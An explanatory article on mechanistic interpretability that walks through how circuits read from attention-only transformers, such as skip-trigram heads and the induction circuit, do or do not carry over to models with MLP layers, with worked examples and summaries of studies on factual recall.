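# How circuits found in attention-only transformers carry over to models with MLP layers

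## Attention-only models, full models and what counts as transfer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so no programmer writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from the network's internals. They use the word "circuit" for a group of the network's parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation.

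In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how several very small transformers predict text. These models had at most two layers and were attention-only, meaning that they had no MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. A full model has both attention heads and MLP layers, as ordinary language models do. Whether the mechanisms of the small models carry over to full models depends on how MLP layers change the algebra and on what counts as the same mechanism.

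### How a transformer computes

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The 2021 models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, $W_E$. Each position in the text then has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every later component adds its output. This vector typically had 768 entries in the 2021 models. At the end, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

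Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then adds a weighted mix of the information at those positions to the stream. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get the inputs to a set of neurons, usually four times as many as the vector has entries. It then applies a nonlinear function to each input and uses a second matrix to bring the result back to the size of the stream. The simplest nonlinear function used is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a smoothed version called GeLU. Newer designs, including the gated layers of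 Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), are also nonlinear.

### Reading a head from its weights

A head has four weight matrices. Two of them, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce a "query" at the present position and a "key" at each position the head might attend to. The match between query and key sets the attention weight. The other two, $W_V$ and $W_O$, produce a "value" at the attended position and write it back into the stream. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the output of a head at position $i$ is

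$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the stream vector at position $j$. The four matrices matter only through two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The first governs where the head attends, the second what it writes once it has attended there.

In the first layer of an attention-only model, the stream contains only token embeddings, so $x_j = W_E t_j$, where $t_j$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$. Multiplying out the matrices then gives two tables, each with one entry for every pair of tokens. An entry in the QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, is how strongly the current token scores an earlier token. An entry in the OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, is how much attending to the first token in the pair raises or lowers the logit of the second.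 With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read, though any single entry has a plain meaning.

Elhage and colleagues then rewrote the whole one-layer model in these terms. Before the unembedding, the stream at position $i$ is the token's own embedding plus the output of every head. Multiplying that sum by $W_U$, and distributing the multiplication over its terms, gives

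$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Path expansion rewrites a product of layers as a sum of separate routes from input tokens to output predictions. The first term, the direct path, passes through no attention head, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to a single head and links an earlier token, the present token and a predicted one. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams.

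The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ depend on the text through a softmax, so the logits are not yet a linear function of the tokens. To make them linear, we can imagine running the model twice, recording every head's attention pattern on the first run and holding the patterns at those values on the second. The logits are then linear in the tokens, meaning that each token in the text contributes its own amount to each logit and these amounts add up. We explain the patterns separately, through the QK circuit.

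*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) states that when the attention weights are frozen, a stack of attention layers is affine (linear plus a constant) to first order around the input that produced those weights. The map from all possible inputs to outputs is not affine.

The 2021 equations also simplify layer normalization, the step in which transformers usually rescale the stream before each layer reads it. Most of this step is linear and can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The rest divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues left out this division because it scales whole paths without mixing them, but the omission makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

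With a second attention layer, heads can build on one another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the smallest case, with one head per layer and the attention patterns left out of the notation. The expansion has four paths: the direct one, one through each head alone, and one through both heads in turn. That last path is an instance of composition, which comes in three forms. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, defines them by the matrix through which the later head takes in the earlier head's output:

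- Q-composition: the earlier output enters the later head's queries, and so affects what that head looks for.
- K-composition: the earlier output enters the keys, and so affects which positions match.
- V-composition: the earlier output enters the values, and so affects what the later head moves. The pair then works like one additional "virtual" head.

Q- and K-composition alter attention patterns, so they appear in the expansion of the later head's QK circuit, whereas V-composition appears in the expansion of the logits. All three can be detected in the weights. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues measure the size of the product $W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV}$ relative to the sizes of its two factors, and compare the result with the value for random matrices. The induction circuit, the best-known mechanism from the 2021 work, depends on K-composition between two heads.

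### Where an MLP layer stops the expansion

Everything so far relies on the fact that applying a matrix to a sum of contributions gives the same result as applying it to each and adding the results, $M(u + v) = Mu + Mv$. An MLP layer lacks this property because it has a nonlinear function between its two matrices. Balogh (2026) explains in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that without this function, the layer would collapse into a single matrix and a constant. Path expansion would then work for MLP layers too.

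A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1, so it subtracts 1 from its input, and two attention heads each supply it with 0.6.

| Heads present | Input after bias | Output with ReLU | Output if the neuron were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Either one alone | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In the linear column, removing one head lowers the output by 0.6 and removing both lowers it by 1.2, so each head has a fixed effect and the effects add. With the ReLU in place, removing either head lowers the output by 0.2, to zero. The two single-head effects therefore sum to 0.4, twice the neuron's original output. Restoring either head after removing both has no effect. There is no correct way to divide the 0.2 between the heads, because the neuron produces it only when both are present.

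*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this. It studies activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation from a different prompt and records how the output changes. The measured effect contains an interaction term, which is the output with both contributions present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. For the neuron above, this is 0.2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.2, and for its linear version it is zero. The paper proves that the term is zero whenever everything downstream is affine. For smooth functions, it bounds the term by how far the patch moves the activations multiplied by how sharply the downstream function curves.

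How much this matters in practice varies by task and model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by importance in two ways, by corrupting heads in an intact run and by restoring them in a corrupted one. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task whose prompt pairs differ by a single word. On a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.51, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. These figures reflect every nonlinearity downstream of a head, including softmax and layer normalization, so they do not isolate the share due to MLP layers.

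Interactions can also make the sum of single-component effects smaller than the joint effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the ways components interact as types of logic gate. The neuron in the table is an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and its linear version is an ADDER. In an OR gate any one input is enough, so removing one changes little and removing all of them changes a lot. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a case of this in GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task. Removing eleven heads together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the single-head effects summed to only 0.67. The group included backup heads, which take over when the main ones are removed. The effects of a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive.

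Heads in attention-only models also interact. In a two-layer model, removing a first-layer head changes what the second-layer heads receive. Path expansion gives each such interaction its own term, which we can inspect because it is built from known matrices and attention patterns, but there is no comparable term for the 0.2 from the ReLU neuron.

### How far the linear account still reaches

An MLP layer does not make the rest of the model unreadable. In a one-layer full model, the attention heads still read token embeddings directly, and the inputs to the neurons, before the nonlinear function acts on them, are still a linear function of the stream. Elhage and colleagues give the formula, ignoring biases and layer normalization. In the notation used above it is

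$$a^{\text{pre}}_i = W_I W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_I W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $W_I$ is the MLP layer's input matrix. This is the expansion of the logits again, with $W_I$ in the place of $W_U$. One can read off how much each token pushes a given neuron up or down, both directly and by way of each head. The step after the neurons is linear as well: $W_U W_O^m$, with $W_O^m$ the layer's output matrix, gives the effect of each neuron's activation on each logit. So in a one-layer model the account breaks at one point only, where each neuron turns its input into its activation.

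Depth makes this worse, because the neurons of a later MLP layer receive the outputs of earlier ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) carries out the expansion for a transformer with two attention layers and two MLP layers. The weighted sum inside an attention layer treats its inputs independently, so, unlike an MLP layer, it passes on as many separate contributions as it receives. In the finished graph, the second MLP layer has six distinct inputs and the unembedding has seven. Each MLP layer remains a single node whose inputs can be listed but whose output cannot be split by source.

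For the same reason, Ferrando and colleagues show that, given the final normalization factor, the final logits in a model of any size are still the sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. A researcher can therefore say that a particular MLP layer raised the logit of "Paris" by some amount. But tracing that amount back to the heads that fed the layer no longer reduces to multiplying matrices.

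Balogh measured how nonlinear trained MLP layers are by replacing one layer at a time with the linear map that best fits its outputs and recording the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model trained for research, the increase was similarly small for most middle layers, but replacing the first MLP layer raised perplexity by 513 percent. Linear approximations may therefore work in the middle of a network, but they seem unlikely to work at the start of a model like Pythia, where the first MLP layer sits between the token embeddings and nearly every attention head. Even when the increase is small, an average over ordinary text can hide cases where a circuit needs the nonlinear step, because Balogh found that the need for nonlinearity was concentrated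 in a small minority of cases that depended on context and that token identity did not predict.

### Why the 2021 work left MLP layers out

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for omitting MLP layers. Attention heads posed problems that had not come up in earlier circuit research on image-recognition networks, and studying heads in isolation allowed a cleaner treatment. They had also had much less success with MLP layers, and they called the omission "a major weakness of our work".

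They had reasons to hope that neurons would be interpretable. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately should encourage each one to represent a single thing, and there are many neurons. In practice they found it hard to form hypotheses about neurons, apart from some near the start of the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a note added in 2023, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, again named MLP layers as its biggest weakness. The team suspected the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A later line of work avoids interpreting the neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, a more readable component that imitates them.

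The 2021 paper also estimated how much an analysis misses by omitting MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. With a stream of $d$ entries, the four attention matrices, taken over all the heads in a layer, have $4d^2$ parameters, and the two MLP matrices, with a hidden width of $4d$, have $8d^2$. That leaves a third for attention, but Elhage and colleagues estimated that less than a third can be understood without considering MLP layers, because many heads interact with MLP layers and those heads' weights make no sense in isolation.

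This argument is about parameters and doesn't measure how much of a model's predictive ability the readable part supports. A small set of heads could matter far more, or far less, than its parameter count suggests. Elhage and colleagues expected some circuits in large models to run mainly through attention, and reported already seeing heads in large models that resembled those in their small ones.

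### Four levels of transfer

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would take for two models to have the same circuit, and proposes five respects in which they might correspond: what the components do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Two models can match in some of these respects but not others. Across nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at very similar points in training, while their positions in the network varied much more.

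For the step from attention-only to full models, position matters little, since a two-layer model has hardly any positions to compare. The 2021 work did, however, make a claim that Trott's list does not cover, namely that one can read the mechanism from the weights alone. Four levels of transfer follow from what that work set out to establish:

- Same behaviour. The full model contains a head that does what its counterpart in the attention-only model does: it attends to the same kind of position and has the same kind of effect on the prediction. Attention patterns and output effects, recorded on suitable text, are the evidence.
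- Same wiring. The behaviour comes from the same connections between heads, for instance K-composition with a head that attends to the previous token. Establishing this takes an intervention, such as cutting the connection and checking that the later head stops working.
- Same account readable from the weights. Multiplying out the embedding, QK and OV matrices still reveals what the head does, without running the model on any text.
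- Same share of performance. The mechanism explains as much of the model's predictive success as it did in the attention-only model.

Evidence of transfer at one level does not establish transfer at the others. Two heads can show the same attention pattern for different reasons, so Trott treats attention patterns as necessary but insufficient evidence of a head's function. If an MLP layer has already transformed the vector that one head passes to another, the wiring may work exactly as before but no longer be readable, because the product of raw matrices no longer describes what the connection carries.

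How much of a model's performance a circuit explains is a separate question, which Barez and colleagues discuss as completeness. They report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the one behaviour it is meant to explain, and that behaviour may be a small part of what the model does. They also write that the induction mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers while its core principle stays the same. This claim concerns behaviour and, more loosely, wiring. It leaves open whether the weights are still readable and how much of the model's performance the mechanism explains.

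## Skip-trigram heads with and without MLP layers

In a one-layer attention-only model, a skip-trigram "A … B C" combines an entry from a head's QK table with an entry from its OV table. The QK entry controls how strongly the current token B attends to an earlier token A, and the OV entry controls how much attending to A changes the logit of a possible next token C.

### Reading the tables

Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of their one-layer models for large entries. One skip-trigram linked "Israel" and a later "K" to "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Many others reflected how the tokenizer splits text. It has a single token for "Ralph" with a leading space, but it splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, as after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attended from "R" back to an earlier, whole "Ralph" and raised the probability of "alph".

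The "Ralph" case is a form of copying, which took up much of the capacity of most heads in these models. Attending to a token raised the probability of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. The QK table limited this to places where the token could plausibly come next. A few heads instead attended based on position, including one that attended mainly to the current or previous token.

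Single entries in the tables can mislead. An entry may be near zero only because another head already does the same job. Scores from two different present tokens also can't be compared directly, because the softmax normalizes scores separately at each position. Elhage and colleagues see no mystery left in the procedure, and compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database.

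### A test for copying

A head's OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, has billions of entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarise whether the head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For the OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. Usually $v$ has both positive and negative entries. For example, it might contrast singular with plural words, with each group raising the logits of its own kind and lowering those of the other.

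A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. The matrix of a head that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what the team saw in the tables.

The test can fail on individual tokens, as a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show:

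$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are positive (1 and 2), but the second column shows that attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 3 and lowers the second token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

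"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports that copying becomes harder to define as models grow. Slightly larger models often have heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the words themselves. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

### The "keep … in bay" error

A head's two tables share only the attended token. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three tokens as a product of two functions:

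$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

In a skip-trigram $a \ldots b \to c$, $a$ is the attended token, $b$ the current token and $c$ the predicted token. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", because "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" are both common phrases. If the attention weight on "keep" is 0.5 in each case, and the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and "bay" are both 4, the head adds 2 to both logits after either word. It therefore promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" as much as the real phrases. Changing the attention weights changes the size of the boosts, but "mind" and "bay" still receive equal boosts after each word.

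Other parts of an attention-only model can correct this error, but the fixes have drawbacks. The direct path could lower the probability of "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, including one about a car parked in bay 4. Adding a second head would also work, since one could handle "in" and the other "at", but each such conflict would then require another head.

An MLP layer placed after the attention layer has a cheaper way out. At the position of "in", the stream holds both the embedding of "in" and whatever the head has written from "keep", so a single neuron can respond to the pair. Let a ReLU neuron receive 1 from the embedding of "in", 1 from the head's output when it attends to "keep", and a bias of −1. Let its output weight lower "bay" by 2 for each unit of activation. Adding up the head's and the neuron's effects gives:

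| Text so far | Neuron's activation | Change in "mind" | Change in "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | 1 | +2 | 0 |
| "keep … at" | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| "in" without "keep" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither "keep" nor "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron removes "keep in bay" without affecting "keep at bay". A second neuron, responding to "keep" and "at", would remove "keep at mind". The nonlinear step is essential because without it, the activation in the last row would be −1, and the first neuron would add 2 to "bay" at every position where neither "keep" nor "in" was present.

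The repair leaves the head's own tables unchanged, so they still show a boost for "keep in bay" even though the model as a whole no longer gives one. Someone reading the weights of a full model may therefore find errors in the tables that don't appear in the model's predictions.

Trained MLP layers could make such repairs, but they may not in practice. Elhage and colleagues often found these errors in one-layer models. For instance, one head linked "Lloyd" and "Catherine", probably because of the author Catherine Lloyd Burns. They asked how much the errors reduced predictive accuracy and whether larger models still make them. They guessed that other effects would partly hide the errors. The later studies of factual recall in full models come closest to addressing the question, but they did not test for these errors directly.

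### Competition for attention

The effect of a table entry is not quite fixed, even without MLP layers. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight on one token depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose "keep" has a score of 3 at the position of "in", and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. The weight on "keep" is $e^3/(e^3 + 20)$, or about 0.5. If one more token appears with a score of 6, the weight falls to about 0.05, and the boost to "mind" drops from 2 to about 0.2. If the OV table's entries for that extra token are zero, its only role is to switch the skip-trigram off, which can't be seen from the entries for "keep", "in" and "mind".

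Because of this competition, a one-layer attention-only model can compute things that no set of skip-trigrams can. Consider strings whose first token is P or R, whose second is X or Y, and whose third is always Q. The next token is "yes" after PXQ and RYQ, and "no" after PYQ and RXQ. If each earlier token adds a fixed amount $u$ to the lead of "yes" over "no", and Q adds nothing, the four strings require

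$$u(P) + u(X) > 0, \quad u(R) + u(Y) > 0, \quad u(P) + u(Y) < 0, \quad u(R) + u(X) < 0.$$

The first two conditions require the sum of all four amounts to be positive, and the last two require it to be negative, so no choice of amounts satisfies them all. A fixed contribution from Q does not help, because it is the same in every string.

Two attention heads can solve the task. The first gives R an enormous score and writes nothing from it, so the head contributes nothing when R is present. It gives P a very low score, so when the string starts with P, it attends to the second token and writes "yes" for X and "no" for Y. The second head swaps the roles of P and R and writes the opposite answers. Both heads give Q a very low score.

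This refutes the claim that a one-layer model is a set of independent skip-trigrams, but defenders of the account can answer that it never needed independence. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that an attention weight technically depends on every earlier token, but note that once the weight is set, the effect on the logits depends only on the attended token. Skip-trigrams can therefore remain the units of the explanation, as long as it includes their competition for attention. A QK entry measures how strongly a token competes, and the token's final weight also depends on the other tokens' entries.

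The harder part of the objection concerns reading a model without its data, because whether a given entry matters depends on which tokens tend to occur together, and the weights do not contain this information. The QK and OV tables, together with the softmax, still describe the one-layer model on any input, whereas an explanation fitted to ordinary text may fail on unusual text. But a reader cannot interpret the tables one entry at a time. The objection also implies that attention-only models differ less from models with MLP layers, since they already have one way to combine earlier tokens nonlinearly.

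### Lookup tables in full models

A head that maps "Israel" to "nes" stores a small fact in its OV table. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for such tables in six models with MLP layers, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. They computed each head's OV table as one would in a one-layer model, without running the model or accounting for its MLP layers.

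They then compared each table with lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital or adjective and comparative. A head's score for a relation was the share of pairs in which the second word was among the highest entries for the first (usually the top 10, but the top 25 for Llama, which has a larger vocabulary). A head counted as implementing the relation if it scored at least 15 percent.

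To check whether the tables agreed with what the heads did in use, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, scores from the weights correlated with scores from these runs at 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names, but only about 0.45 for matching companies with products or works with locations. For giving a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt.

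They also removed the heads that scored highest for a relation and tested the model on questions that needed that relation. The table gives some of the accuracies for Pythia-12B, including those after removing the same number of random heads for comparison.

| Relation | All heads present | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
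| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Copying a word | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on other relations almost unchanged, going from 0.89 to 0.90. Removing the heads for adjectives had a less specific effect, lowering accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. These experiments could remove up to 150 heads from Pythia-12B, so they do not identify a single head that implements a relation. Many heads implemented each relation to differing degrees, and some implemented several relations. In the Llama models, the drops in accuracy were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in the comparison runs.

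This is good evidence that the OV half of a skip-trigram head carries over to full models and can often still be read from the weights. Elhelo and Geva did not analyse the QK half, so their tables show what a head writes but not when it attends. Their method also worked less well in the early and last layers. When they had GPT-4o describe the strongest entries of heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, it found a pattern in only 20 to 60 percent of heads in those layers, compared with 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers. They suggest that early heads may compute general-purpose features that do not correspond to output tokens. Some researchers adjust for the first MLP layer by replacing a token's raw embedding with its effective embedding, which is the token's vector after that layer has processed it.

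### Recalling facts about longer names

Single-token countries are easy to handle because each has its own row in a head's OV table. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so no row corresponds to the whole name. Some part of the model has to combine these tokens before a head can retrieve anything about the person.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple". Each prompt has a subject, a relation and an answer, also called an attribute.

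The first experiment blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of several layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the remaining words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject.

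Geva and colleagues then examined the residual stream at the subject's last token. They converted the vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. For GPT-2 XL, the average of the subject's raw token embeddings gave about 4 percent. To find which components added this information, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers to zero at that position. Zeroing early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

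The final step, extracting the answer, takes place mostly in attention. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. At the subject position, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so the heads did more than pass on the top-ranked token. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment. Giving the attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer cut the extraction rate by up to half.

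A skip-trigram head and an extracting head both attend to an earlier word and raise the logit of something associated with it. The one-layer skip-trigram head reads the token "Israel", and its OV table has to supply the whole association. The extracting head reads a vector to which MLP layers have already added many facts about the subject, so it may only have to extract facts of a certain kind.

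Geva and colleagues' examination of the weights is consistent with this. They checked whether the answer was among the top 10 entries for any of the subject's tokens in some head's OV table. This was true in 30.2 percent of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. In most cases, then, the association did not appear in a table built from raw embeddings. A head may still hold some of these associations in a form that raw embeddings do not reveal, so the figures do not measure how much knowledge the heads store.

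### Adding up partial answers

When a head extracts facts about a subject, something must ensure that the right one wins. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this in Pythia-2.8B with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They split the final logits by component, and divided each head's contribution further according to the tokens it attended to. Four sources of the answer emerged:

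- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise facts about it. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they might raise "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many possible answers to it, such as the names of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the final position also raise many possible answers to the relation, without favouring the correct one.

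The correct answer is both a fact about the subject and a possible answer to the relation, so every source supports it. Excluding some components that lowered the answer's logit, subject heads supplied 18 percent of that logit, relation heads 24, mixed heads 27 and MLP layers 30. The balance varied a good deal between relations. When Chughtai and colleagues cut the subject heads' direct path to the output, the loss (prediction error) rose by 250 percent on questions about an object's country but by only 17 percent on questions about an athlete's sport. Cutting the path from the MLP layers raised the loss on the sport questions by 483 percent.

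The subject heads have a flaw like "keep in bay". Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still promote "basketball". Their output depends on the subject, and the question can affect it only by changing how much they attend to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found a few heads whose attention changed in this way, but judged the effect relatively unimportant. Other components usually outweigh the unwanted answer without removing it. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

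This is roughly what Elhage and colleagues expected of larger models, where other effects would partly hide the error. The parallel is only suggestive, because there were few prompts, a prompt counted only if the model ranked the right answer in its top ten, and facts differ from set phrases. Larger models may also do better. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues saw relation heads that favoured the right answer because earlier heads had moved information about the subject to the relation's position.

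### Facts in attention weights or in MLP weights

No one has shown that a transformer needs MLP layers to store facts. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can store them in either its attention layer or its MLP layer. In their task, each text contains one subject token and one relation token among meaningless tokens, and the model must give the matching answer at the end.

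The attention-only solution adds up partial answers, as Pythia does. The heads attend only to the subject and the relation. The OV circuit maps each of these to all of its answers, and the correct answer scores highest because it is in both sets. For "France" and "capital", both words raise the score of "Paris", but only "capital" raises the score of "Rome".

The proof assumes that no two relations share an answer. Without this assumption, the sum can give two answers the same score. Mozart was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna, and both cities are also birthplaces of other people. "Mozart" and "born in" would therefore each raise the scores of both cities equally. In the solution with an MLP layer, the heads only bring the two vectors together at the final position, and the MLP layer maps each combined vector to its answer. It can give "Mozart" with "born in" a different answer from "Mozart"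 with "died in", just as the neuron in the earlier example separated "keep … in" from "keep … at".

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a simple construction of such a layer, with three neurons for every pair of subject and answer. Given any two of a fact's subject, relation and answer, the layer recovers the third. The construction uses orthogonal embeddings. Nichani and colleagues need fewer parameters because they allow the embeddings to overlap.

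In both solutions, the number of parameters required grows nearly in proportion to the number of facts. Experiments with small models trained on 32 subjects and 32 relations confirmed the trade-off between MLP and attention parameters. Models with fewer of one and more of the other still reached an accuracy near 1, though a minimum of attention was always necessary because the heads have to pick out the relevant tokens. The enrichment by MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is therefore a result of training, and theory does not require it in every model with MLP layers.

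Models seem to differ in which components they use to recall facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embedding to disrupt the model's answer, then restored the original output of one component at the subject's last token. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers generally did the most to recover the answer. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, restoring early attention layers also had large effects, particularly in the 1.5-billion-parameter versions.

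Choe and colleagues got a different result in a second test, where they restored the stream at the subject's last token but kept one kind of component in its corrupted state. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting the most influential attention layers reduced the recovery by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for MLP layers. They argue that this test understates the importance of attention, because information can bypass a blocked layer. In a third test, they set component outputs to zero, and early attention was again important in most Qwen models.

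These results are not enough to conclude that Qwen models store facts in attention. Early attention at the last token of a name also gathers information from the name's earlier tokens. Removing it would damage recall even if the facts were stored in the MLP layers, because those layers would no longer receive the full name.

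## The induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model

The "R … alph" skip-trigrams let a one-layer model repeat the name "Ralph", but only because training had stored that particular pair of tokens in a head's tables. A two-layer attention-only model can do this for any token, by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting whatever came after it. Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second, which together form the induction circuit.

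### How the two heads work together

Take the text "a b c a b", an example from Barez and colleagues. If the pattern repeats, the next token is "c".

At every position, the previous-token head attends one place back and adds a record of the token there to the residual stream. At "c" it writes "b", so the stream there contains both "c" itself and the information that "b" came before it. The induction head then forms its query at the last position from the present token, "b", and forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Only one key matches:

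| Position | Token | Key | Match with the query "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | nothing before it | no |
| 2 | b | preceded by a | no |
| 3 | c | preceded by b | yes |
| 4 | a | preceded by c | no |
| 5 | b | preceded by a | no |

The induction head therefore attends to position 3, and its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit of "c". Position 2 also contains a "b", but the head does not attend to it because the keys encode the preceding token. This shift by one position separates an induction head from the copying heads of a one-layer model. When the current token has no earlier copy, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

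A single layer cannot do this, because the residual stream at "c" initially contains no information about "b" for a head to match. Two layers with one head each are enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained such a model to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels. The model had no MLP layers, which the paper describes as "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand".

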